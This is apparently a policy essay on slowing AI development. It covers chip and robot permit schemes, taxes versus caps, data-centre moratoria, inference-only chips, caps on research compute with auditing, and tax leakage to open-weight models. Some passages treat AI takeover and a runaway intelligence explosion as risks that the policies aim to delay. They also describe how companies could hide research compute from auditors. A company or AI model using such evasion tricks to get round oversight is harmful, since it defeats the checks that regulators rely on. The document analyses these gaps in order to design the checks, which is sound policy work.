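Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, uses permits on a far larger scale. The United States, China and their partners let production of AI chips and robots grow about fourfold a year and confine AI-run industry to special zones that inspectors can enter. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens, as the blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The planners put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

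A limit of fourfold growth per year would have no effect on an industry whose computing power triples every year. The limit restricts growth in the scenario because AI and robots have begun to build factories.

The chip figure is consistent with the plan's other numbers. If the world's total of 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 grew fourfold a year for three years, it would reach 12.8 billion, and the American limit would be 39 per cent of that.

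The robot figure is harder to believe. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision gears caps the output of humanoid robots at roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times the present level, which implies that present output is around 17,000. If output quadrupled every year from 2026, factories would make about 68 million humanoids in 2032, bringing the total ever made to about 90 million, and the United States would need nearly all of them to reach its limit. If output instead doubled every ten months, the fast end of Epoch AI's range for mature kinds of robot, the world would make only about 2.5 million in 2032 and nobody would need a permit. Other machines may also count as robots. Counting them would make the figure easier to reach, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to build fewer machines with more arms each.

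Whether $200,000 is a reasonable permit price depends on what a robot's work is worth. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works 6,000 hours a year for five years. After paying for the robot and the permit, its owner breaks even if each hour of work earns about $8 more than electricity and repairs cost. Most American workers earn well over that, so the permit price looks low if robots are as good as people. But 80 million robots would work about 1.7 times as many hours as all employed Americans do now, and that much extra labour could push the price of an hour's work down to about $8.

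A price of $200,000 per robot permit roughly fits the plan's promise of a $45,000 dividend for every citizen in 2032. Paying that to 340 million people would cost about $15 trillion. If the American fleet grew from 20 million to 80 million robots in a year, the 60 million new permits would raise $12 trillion, and chip permits could raise the rest.

In Rodriguez and Cox's account, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033, even with the limit. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* gives 50 per cent for 2032 and reports that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how much automated research achieves and how fast new technology spreads. Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The limit therefore slows the robots' arrival but doesn't save most jobs, so the dividend has to make up for lost wages.

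The limit doesn't stop capability from growing either. Plan A pauses capability separately, from 2035 to 2040, and the permitted growth in chips makes that pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have stopped improving their AI while their computing power doubles every six months, which matches Plan A's rate of fourfold a year. In this model, a country that cheats has more chips to use each month. The time the country that is behind would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the other side much less time to notice and respond.

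In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, because deterring a secret project would by then require more monitoring than the two countries are willing to pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, still well short of five years. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact durations mean little by themselves, but they suggest that a long pause needs a tighter limit on chips than Plan A's. If computing power only doubled each year, the agreement would last roughly twice as long.

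The two governments would also have to agree on each country's share. An equal limit per person would allow China about four times as many chips and robots as the United States. Shares based on what each country already owns would favour the United States in chips and China in robots.

The limit would not cover ordinary electronics at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, if consumer chip production were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would also require permits for those chips or make manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI.

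### Choosing between a price and a quantity

If a government knew exactly what it would cost companies to give up computing power, a tax and a limit could produce the same result. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows which is better when the government misjudges that cost.

Three quantities matter:

- b is the slope of the marginal benefit: how much the value of giving up one more unit of computing falls with each unit companies have already given up.
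- c is the slope of the marginal cost: how much the cost of giving up one more unit rises.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost.

The expected advantage of a tax over a limit is then

Δ = σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

A tax does better than a limit when the marginal benefit is flatter than the marginal cost, and worse when the marginal benefit is steeper. Suppose the slope of the marginal cost, c, is 2 and the government misjudges the marginal cost by 6. Under a limit, companies give up the planned amount even if it costs far more than expected. Under a tax, they give up three units more or fewer than planned, because 6/2 = 3. The table shows how much value each mistake destroys compared with the best possible choice.

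| Slope of marginal benefit (b) | Loss under a limit | Loss under a tax | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | Tax |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Either |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | Limit |

felipecalerof reaches a similar rule for AI. If harm jumps at some level of computing, he favours a cap, and if it grows smoothly, he favours a tax. He therefore recommends caps against misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and taxes against unemployment, since the hundredth lost job probably does about as much damage as the ninety-ninth. A tax also lets the most valuable uses continue. The government knows roughly what it will cost the industry, whereas a badly chosen cap could ruin it.

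The argument for caps is weaker if nobody knows at what level of computing the jump in harm occurs. Suppose catastrophe becomes possible at some level between 100 and 200 units, and every level is equally likely. Each extra unit in that range then adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching the dangerous level, so expected harm rises steadily. The marginal benefit of reducing computing is therefore constant, and a tax is the better choice under Weitzman's rule. A government unwilling to accept any risk would still set a limit at 100 units.

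A better reason for a cap is that AI's value and its danger may rise together. If models turn out to be more capable than expected, companies will want more computing power and pay the tax to get it, just when the risk is also higher than expected. A cap would limit computing power no matter how much companies were willing to pay.

Chips also accumulate much faster than carbon dioxide, for which economists often prefer a tax to a limit. One year's emissions add only about 2 per cent to the extra carbon already in the air, so an error of a few per cent in a single year hardly matters. When computing power triples every year, two thirds of the total is less than a year old, so a single year's mistake can be serious. But a limit on chips doesn't hold AI capability constant, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system.

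For jobs, the case for a tax depends on each additional job loss doing about as much harm as the last. If a country can retrain only a million people a year, the second million to lose their jobs in that year will suffer more than the first. The marginal benefit of slowing deployment then rises steeply as more jobs are lost, and a cap on deployment might be better than a tax.

felipecalerof opposes permit trading for computation in particular. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a FLOP at a frontier laboratory may be much more dangerous than one at a start-up. If all permits are alike, the laboratory can buy them from a hospital, and the cap holds while the risk grows. Separate permits for research would prevent this, though inspectors would then have to check what each chip was doing.

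### Data-centre moratoria

The limits that American voters have adopted apply to data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia's count for all of 2026 is 46 out of 47.

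The measures vary a lot. Many apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

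Most of these voters were not trying to slow AI. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes anger about electricity bills and pollution, and finds that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. An advocacy group estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts only 265,967 votes on local moratoria, well under 1 per cent of a midterm electorate. Of those votes, 77 per cent were for restrictions.

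A town's ban mostly sends the project to another town, and a 180-day pause can only delay it. State action could matter more. Slade and colleagues say Texas overtook Virginia in data-centre growth in August. Texas has paused new connections to its power grid during an energy audit, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. Slade and colleagues also count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who backed a federal moratorium. But Congress has 535 voting members, and President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto a bill.

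A worldwide moratorium on data-centre expansion would slow AI far more than any tax now before Congress. Suppose data centres could draw no more power than today, but each year their owners replaced a quarter of their chips with new ones that did twice as much work per watt. Computing power would grow by 25 per cent a year instead of tripling. After two years, AI capability would be about seven months behind where it would otherwise have been if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, and up to 19 months behind if algorithmic progress slowed along with computing.

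felipecalerof objects that a moratorium restricts customers' use as much as research. It would hold back weaker models that do little harm, as well as specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Society would also have less chance to practise with mild forms of AI before stronger ones arrive.

The effect on customers could be worse than he suggests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least two and a half times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving customers. If a developer can't get more machines and fears falling behind its rivals, it may protect its research and raise prices for customers. The moratorium would then slow the use of AI more than the growth of its capabilities. A developer short of money would instead cut research to keep serving customers, because it needs the revenue.

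Limits on the size of data centres are less blunt. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 25-megawatt site holds about 16,700 chips, enough to serve many customers but far too few for a leading training run unless the developer links several sites. A government could also regulate how companies allocate their computing power instead of limiting construction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers.

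### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a production limit designed to leave customers unaffected. Factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train new frontier models. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. It would stop frontier training for about ten years, provided the United States and China both agreed and could check on each other.

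Training a model involves repeatedly measuring its errors, working out how each of its internal numbers contributed to them, and adjusting those numbers. Running a finished model, called inference, only requires the calculation from question to answer. An inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for training, and its maker could also restrict it to approved models. In the strictest version, the model's numbers are wired into the chip and nobody can change them. Such chips already exist, but they sell poorly because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback, as Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

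Until the new chips replaced the old ones, governments would have to find the existing training chips and verify that nobody was training with them. Fithian thinks this is feasible because training takes so much hardware. By his estimate, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Scientists could still use training chips at a few sites under international supervision.

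Better algorithms are the main threat to a ten-year pause. If they keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 460 in three years. Even if the reduction is only twofold a year, the same run will take about 3,100 chips in five years and 100 in ten. Fithian and his colleagues accept that the length of the pause depends on these gains. A lack of chips for experiments would slow the gains, but perhaps not enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime that goes further by sending all new AI chips to monitored data centres, banning training above a threshold and restricting research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

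Inference-only chips could also help with training indirectly, because a model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning are inference. A cheater could run these attempts on millions of legal chips and update the model on a much smaller number of hidden training chips. Restricting each chip to approved models would make this harder, because the model making the attempts has to keep changing.

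This proposal does almost nothing to protect jobs. It keeps models at their present level but makes them cheaper to run, so companies would adopt them faster. For the same reason it would cost AI companies less than a moratorium on data centres. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that a pause in developing new models would not slow growth by much.

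### Who profits from scarcity

When leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the analyst Gil Luria told the same newspaper that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to shape regulation and so "prevent competition". His objection applies strongly to production limits, because scarcity makes existing assets more valuable. In the chip example, free permits raised Nvidia's margin from $30 billion to $32 billion even though it sold a fifth fewer chips. If the price of old chips also rises by a quarter, a company that owns a million of them, worth $20,000 each before the rise, gains $5 billion.

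Limits on data centres have apparently begun to benefit the owners of approved sites. National Law Review reports early market commentary that sites with permission and power are becoming more valuable, and expects their owners to face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Investors in chip makers, which were not being offered free permits, reacted differently to talk of a slowdown. Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent and AMD's 4 per cent on the first trading day after Anthropic's chief executive called for one.

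An auction removes the windfall to chip makers, and a yearly tax on installed chips could recover part of their owners' gain. The government could also reserve some permits for new companies. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling spare allowances, but a start-up that sells its allowances gives up the computing it needs to grow. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to auction permits than to reject a limit. A moratorium is harder to defend on this point, because existing owners benefit from scarcity without paying for it.

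### Why the limit should start with output

Another objection is that chip factories take too long to build for any limit to matter. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed more than four years to begin mass production there. If dangerous AI is two or three years away, a ban on new factories will come too late, because existing and nearly finished factories will make all the chips used to develop it.

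That is a sound objection to restricting construction, but a limit on chip output works immediately. If computing power would have grown from 100 to 300 this year and the government halves chip production, it grows to 200 instead. The industry is then between seven weeks and four and a half months behind where it would have been, depending on how closely progress in algorithms follows growth in computing power.

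felipecalerof would not restrict factories at all, because the damage to the rest of the economy would be overwhelming. Phones, cars and medical equipment need chips too, and a factory that makes advanced processors for AI can often make them for other products. A limit on AI chips alone would cause less damage, but it would leave factories with spare capacity that they could use as soon as the limit ended. In a slowdown meant to last ten years, the government would eventually have to restrict the equipment as well. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each one travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so inspectors would at least have no trouble finding them.

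## Taxing or capping the compute used for AI research

A tax on what customers pay can lead an AI company to do more research, because it can use the same chips for research without paying the tax. A government that mainly wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities could instead tax or cap research compute and let companies serve as many customers as they like.

### How a tax on customers can push chips into research

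A tax on AI revenue can lead a developer to use more compute for research. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for a year and uses 70,000 for research and 30,000 to serve customers. The 5,000 least profitable customer chips bring in $50,000 each. The developer expects that each would add $47,000 to its later profits if used for research, so it keeps them serving customers. The government then introduces a 10 per cent revenue tax, and customers refuse to pay more. Those 5,000 chips now earn $45,000 each after tax, so the developer moves them to research, which increases its research compute by about 7 per cent.

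The company also has less money. Its sales fall by $250 million, and the tax takes $275 million of what remains. If it had to save the whole $525 million by renting fewer research chips, it would give up 26,250 of them and do 30 per cent less research than before the tax. Research grows only if investors, lenders or cuts elsewhere supply at least $425 million. A company that funds itself from sales would probably not move the chips.

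The incentive also depends on how long the company expects the tax to last. Under a permanent tax, revenue from the better models will be taxed too, so the $47,000 falls to $42,300 and the company keeps using the chips to serve customers. If the company expects the rate to rise, it has even more reason to sell now. The shift is therefore most likely under a temporary tax, or at a company that wants stronger models for its own use.

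Even without a tax, Anthropic has shifted its compute towards research. Customers used at most 44 per cent of its compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later, according to Tom's Hardware, although revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so it could probably have sold much of what it kept for research.

### A tax, a cap and a limit on single runs

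felipecalerof puts the final training run at only about 10 per cent of a company's research compute, mainly on the basis of one estimate for one laboratory in one year. Limiting large runs alone would leave most experiments untouched. He therefore proposes a tax on total research compute that rises with scale, a hard cap above it, and a separate limit on each training run. The numbers in this example are invented.

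| Research compute over a year | Rule |
|---|---|
| First 50,000 H100-equivalents | No tax |
| 50,000 to 200,000 | 10% tax |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 50% tax |
| 400,000 to 500,000 | 200% tax |
| Above 500,000 | Forbidden without an approved safety case |
| Any single training run | At most 10^27 FLOP |

If chips cost $20,000 each, a company that used 450,000 of them for research would pay $9 billion for the chips and $4.3 billion in tax. Its next chip would cost $60,000, including tax. A start-up with 40,000 chips would owe no tax.

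The tax is meant for gradual harms and the cap for sudden ones, but together they leave a gap that the limit on single training runs closes. At 40 per cent of top speed, 500,000 H100s perform about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A company could stop experimenting and use all of that to train one giant model, giving up future algorithmic improvements for an immediate gain in capability. The limit prevents this by holding each model to about 15 per cent of the year's compute budget. Inspectors would also find one huge run easier to recognise than thousands of experiments.

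A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a company can manage the risks of its plans. A regulator that accepted one might raise the company's cap from 500,000 to 600,000. This would give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety research, but the regulator would have to judge scientific questions on which experts disagree. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and that a hostile government could use such judgements against a company it disliked. A limit on compute leaves less room for such pressure or abuse.

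### From minimum shares to a 15 per cent cap

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed reserving at least 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Reserving 100 per cent for customers would amount to a pause, which the group would use as a stopgap if there were no time to prepare anything better.

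Safety and capabilities research overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to separate them. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of the safety work and nearly all its code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be funding discoveries that its rivals could copy. But researchers might avoid testing the company's production systems as a result, which would make their work less useful. The group would start with a safety share of 5 per cent and raise it only once the rules worked.

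Three months later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a cap on capabilities research itself. In its example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for this research and 19 per cent for customers. Under a cap of 20 per cent, customers would get 51 per cent, and safety research and checks for misuse would get 11 per cent each. The paper's estimate of the delay assumes a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027.

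Cutting research from 64 to 15 per cent means dividing it by 4.3. If e is 1, a government would need a tax of about 330 per cent to do the same. A lower rate might be enough, because the company could earn money by using the chips to serve customers instead.

Shifting compute from research to customers would make AI spread faster. Raising customers' share from 19 to 51 per cent would give them 2.7 times as much compute, an increase that would take about seven months at the growth rate Bain found. The cap therefore suits a government that fears dangerous future models, but it could speed up the job losses that worry Johnson.

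### Where the one-year delay comes from

Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a runaway process in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next. They call the estimate rough and have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal.

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress with its AI Futures Model. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version to calculate what happens if a company cuts its experiments, automated researchers and final training runs to a tenth.

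The company keeps the models it already has, but new training adds to them only a tenth as fast, so progress at first slows tenfold. Software continues to improve, which makes each remaining chip more useful, and part of the lost speed returns. Because the company has fewer chips, it needs better software to reach any given capability. Each software improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the company never recovers all the speed it lost. The lasting slowdown works out as

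slowdown = (f × k^β)^(1/(1 + β)),

where k is the cut in compute, f is the resulting cut in research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With k = 10, f = 4 and β = 1, progress is 6.3 times slower. If ideas never got harder to find, it would be four times slower, and if they got harder extremely quickly, it would be ten times slower.

Across the group's range of assumptions, the median slowdown is about sixfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast software is improving now. Another important input, the effect of experiment compute on software progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats all training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to restart training from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be larger.

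If a smaller cut works in the same way, dividing research compute by 4.3 makes progress about three times slower. Six months of progress would then take 18 months, a one-year delay. But this calculation assumes that the company's hardware stays constant, and under a percentage cap, research compute can grow as the company adds hardware. If the company's total compute triples every year, 15 per cent of it will equal today's 64 per cent after about 16 months.

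Allowing for this growth, the delay formula gives six months if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year regardless of the cap, and 16 months if algorithmic progress depends entirely on research compute, a range that includes one year. As with a constant percentage tax, the delay would not keep growing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the pace would return to normal in the long run. But that model rules out an intelligence explosion, so it can't be used to check how long a cap would delay one.

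The AI Futures Project also recognises that a cap fixed at a constant share of compute would cause most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas the group would rather have the extra time later. To make research compute double each year instead of tripling, the government would have to lower the cap by a third every year, from 15 per cent to 10 and then to 6.7.

The estimate also depends on how soon the explosion would otherwise begin. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks the AI Futures Project puts it too high. If that happens early in the year, a cap that starts in January may have only a few months to work before AI is doing much of the research.

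*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for measures that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had discussed the day before. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for AI research until some time after building it.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |
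| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The last estimate is so low because research continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The rows measure different milestones, but capping research clearly slows AI progress far more than delaying one run does.

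Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to negotiate a longer-lasting arrangement such as Plan A.

A research cap could also end suddenly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that chips built up during a slowdown would speed an intelligence explosion if the agreement collapsed. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, the chips would be serving customers, but if the cap ended, the company could move them back to research within days and multiply its research compute by 4.3.

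### Checking what the chips did

Larsen and Dean propose that each company record every job on its chips, along with who ran it, which model and data it used, how long it took and whether its output went into training. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Any job that helps make models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

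An invented company with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 2.4 million chip-hours to account for each day.

| Job | Chip-hours | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 1,200,000 | Customers |
| Coding sessions saved for training | 60,000 | Capabilities |
| Testing a new training method | 240,000 | Capabilities |
| Writing practice problems for the next model | 60,000 | Capabilities |
| Checking requests for misuse | 260,000 | Safeguards |
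| Safety experiments that don't improve the model | 260,000 | Other research |
| Spare, broken or newly delivered chips | 170,000 | Idle |
| No record | 150,000 | Unknown |

The recorded capabilities work comes to exactly 15 per cent. If the unrecorded hours were also research, the true figure would be 21 per cent. The auditor therefore has to know how many chips the company has, which a chip register would show, and check that the chips reported as idle are not in use.

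Companies use several kinds of chip, so the auditor has to convert their hours into a common unit. By total processing performance, an hour on Nvidia's B200 equals about 2.25 hours on an H100. This conversion is easy to check, but a company that gets twice as much computation from each chip could do twice as much research under the same cap. felipecalerof would count the FLOP performed, including those in failed experiments. That would close the loophole, but the auditor would have to trust the company's measurements more.

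As a simple test, he also suggests subtracting the compute that served customers from the company's total and comparing the rest with the research compute it reported. A dishonest company could beat this test by recording research as customer service. The AI Futures Project would therefore give auditors inside companies almost the same access as employees. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

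Slower cables between server racks would provide a physical check on large training runs. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data when they train a large model together, but customers mostly receive text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers replacing the current cables, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes a second. The chips could still serve customers, but a large training run across many racks would be very slow. Small experiments that fit within one rack could continue at full speed, so auditors would still need the records.

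### Synthetic data, customer sessions and split companies

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generates. Producing it looks exactly like serving customers, because in both cases a finished model answers requests. felipecalerof would count as research compute any computation that a company controls and that helps its research, including services it buys. Otherwise a developer could pay another company to generate ten million solved programming problems and report no research compute. The AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data.

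Real customers' sessions are harder to classify, because the company may decide only later to train on them. A company might use 51 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 15 per cent for capabilities research. If it later trained on all the customer sessions, 66 per cent of its compute would have contributed to stronger models. Larsen and Dean count the compute used for sessions that end up in training as capabilities compute, so the company would have to correct its earlier records. The AI Futures Project's August proposal forbids any training on customer data, which is simpler to check but would deprive developers of some of their most realistic examples of work.

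A company under a fixed cap of 500,000 chips could split in two and claim a million between the two halves. felipecalerof proposes counting related companies' chips together, which would require the regulator to trace owners, contracts and shared staff. Two companies with different owners could still exchange results.

A cap set as a percentage of a developer's total compute gives the developer an incentive to enlarge that total. Under a 15 percent cap, a developer with 100,000 chips may use 15,000 of them for capabilities research. If it buys a cloud business that serves customers with another 100,000 chips, it may use 30,000, even though nobody has reduced any research. The largest technology companies could do this most easily. A regulator could prevent it by counting only the compute that serves the developer's own models, but the developer could then enlarge the total by offering those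 models at a loss.

### Thresholds before limits

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would have the government intervene only when there is evidence of severe risk. The government would first define which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would use incentives to shift its compute and staff from that research to safety, protection against AI's harms, or wider use of existing models. A tax on the dangerous research would fit this design. The institute accepts that AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

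It recommends that any such policy apply only to research that could cause serious and irreversible harm. The policy should not slow the use of existing AI, put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse, and it should have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small. A permanent 15 per cent cap would probably fail this last test.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the downsides, particularly because governments may regulate badly. For now, they mostly recommend preparations, such as better reporting by AI companies and a data centre where outsiders can verify how the chips are used.

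The institute also found mixed evidence that automated research was already speeding up AI. Anthropic measured a faster trend with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI found no recent acceleration as of August. The institute assumed that AI time horizons on software tasks double about every seven months, while METR's newer figure is 3.6 months. At METR's rate, time horizons could grow tenfold if thresholds take a year to negotiate, which is the strongest argument for starting with Larsen and Dean's records even without a cap.

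### Followers catching up

A cap restricts only companies large enough to reach it. If the leader uses a million chips for research and its closest rival uses 400,000, a cap of 400,000 removes the leader's whole advantage in research compute without slowing the rival. felipecalerof warns that this would let followers catch up with the leader, which makes some risks worse. More companies could build the most dangerous models, and each would have a smaller lead, and so less time for caution. He suggests that a limit on the whole field's research might also be needed, partly because companies learn from one another's published work.

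A percentage cap keeps the companies that obey it in the same order. If both companies go from 64 to 15 per cent, the leader still has two and a half times as much research compute as its rival. But an American cap would not apply to Chinese developers, and Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones, for example by training on the answers of American models. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development stopped.

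Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If both now devote 64 per cent of their compute to research and only the American laboratory cuts its share to 15 per cent, it would have about 18 per cent less research compute than the Chinese laboratory. Its research would then be about 10 per cent slower, assuming the same relationship between compute and speed. The Chinese laboratory would gain on it by only about a month a year through its own research, and somewhat faster if it kept copying the American laboratory's work.

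These figures suggest that the United States could accept Larsen and Dean's one-year delay and stay ahead, though Chinese companies might obtain more chips or move more of them into research. It is unclear whether American politicians would accept a smaller lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer.

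## Relocation abroad and open-weight models

When one country taxes AI on its own, part of the taxed activity moves out of the tax's reach instead of stopping, which economists call leakage. A tax on data centres mainly pushes activity to other countries, while a tax on AI services mainly pushes users to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because their developers publish the parameters. A government can stop much of the leakage abroad by taxing customers where they live, but nobody yet has a good way to tax a model that a company runs for itself.

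### Four kinds of leakage

Suppose the United States taxes AI at 20 per cent. An American developer can build its next data centre in Mexico and serve the same customers from there. A customer can buy from a foreign provider. A company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so there is no sale to tax. Even if no one avoids the tax, developers in China can catch up while American ones slow down.

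The table shows how exposed each instrument is if one country adopts it alone, with a worldwide limit for comparison.

| Instrument | Data centres abroad | Foreign providers | Self-hosted open models | Rivals catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or token tax on domestic sellers | Little | High | High | Little |
| Revenue or token tax on domestic customers | Little | Little, if foreign sellers register | High | Little |
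| Tax on data centres or installed chips | High | High | Some | Some |
| Cap on research compute inside the country | High | Little | Little | High |
| Cap on a company's research compute worldwide | Little, unless the company moves | Little | Little | High |
| Worldwide limit on chip production | None | None | Little | Little |

A revenue tax helps rivals little because it hardly slows the development of AI capabilities. A research cap helps them most, and may also drive data centres abroad, depending on how the law is worded. If the law counts every chip an American company uses for research, wherever the chip is, the company can't avoid the cap by building data centres in Mexico.

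### Taxing AI where the customer is

Irwin and colleagues propose collecting their token tax in the country where the customer uses the AI. A provider that bills a customer in Greece or Argentina for tokens would owe the tax there, even if the computation happens in a low-tax country. This would also give some revenue to countries without AI developers.

The European Union already treats imported digital services this way under its value-added tax (VAT). Each company in a supply chain charges VAT on what it sells and reclaims the VAT on what it buys, so the final consumer bears the cost. When an American company sells a €20 chatbot subscription to someone in Athens, it adds Greek VAT at 24 per cent, or €4.80. It works out where the customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, the location of the bank and the IP address. It can file a single return in one EU country, which passes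 the money on to the others.

Business customers account for the tax themselves. A German carmaker that buys AI from abroad reports the VAT on its own return, so responsibility falls on a company that German inspectors can visit. But the carmaker normally deducts the same amount on the same return and pays nothing. To slow the use of AI at work, a government would have to forbid the deduction. At a rate of 10 per cent, a carmaker with €1 million of foreign AI purchases would then owe €100,000, the same as if it had bought from a German seller.

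The United States has no VAT, but a 2018 Supreme Court ruling lets states require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax, so an American version would not need an entirely new system.

Some sales would still escape the tax. A small provider with no office or assets in the country can ignore the tax authority, which then has to intercept card payments or block the service. A multinational can buy AI through a foreign subsidiary and send home only the results. An American insurer can also hire a claims-handling company in India that uses AI there and sends back only finished work, which a tax on tokens doesn't cover.

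### Running the model yourself

Self-hosting is a bigger gap because there is no seller. Irwin and colleagues describe a company that stops buying from AI providers and runs an open model internally, where regulators can't see it. Their token audit can't cover a company that uses its own machines. The tax office would have to find out which companies use AI to do their work before it could count any tokens.

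They suggest research on an international chip register, tracking mechanisms built into chips, and secure hardware that can prove how a chip was used. A tax office could not use any of these tools now.

Part of the problem may be easier to solve, because many companies run open models on rented machines, and the cloud company knows how many chip-hours each customer bought. A government could tax those hours instead of tokens. It would have much more trouble taxing a company that keeps a few dozen gaming cards in its own office, especially if the chip register exempts such cards.

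Self-hosting defeats the tax if the goal is to protect jobs, because an untaxed open model can still replace a paralegal. It undermines the tax less if the goal is to slow capability gains. A company that switches to self-hosting no longer pays a frontier developer, which then has less to spend on research, and the open model's developer earns nothing from a copy that someone else runs.

### The tax rate at which a company switches

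Open models limit how high a tax on AI services can go. Suppose a task costs P on a closed model before tax and c on an open one, including the cost of hosting it. The open model fails more often, by a share g of all tasks, and each failure costs the company F, mostly in employees' time. The company switches when the tax rate t is high enough that

t > (c + gF)/P − 1.

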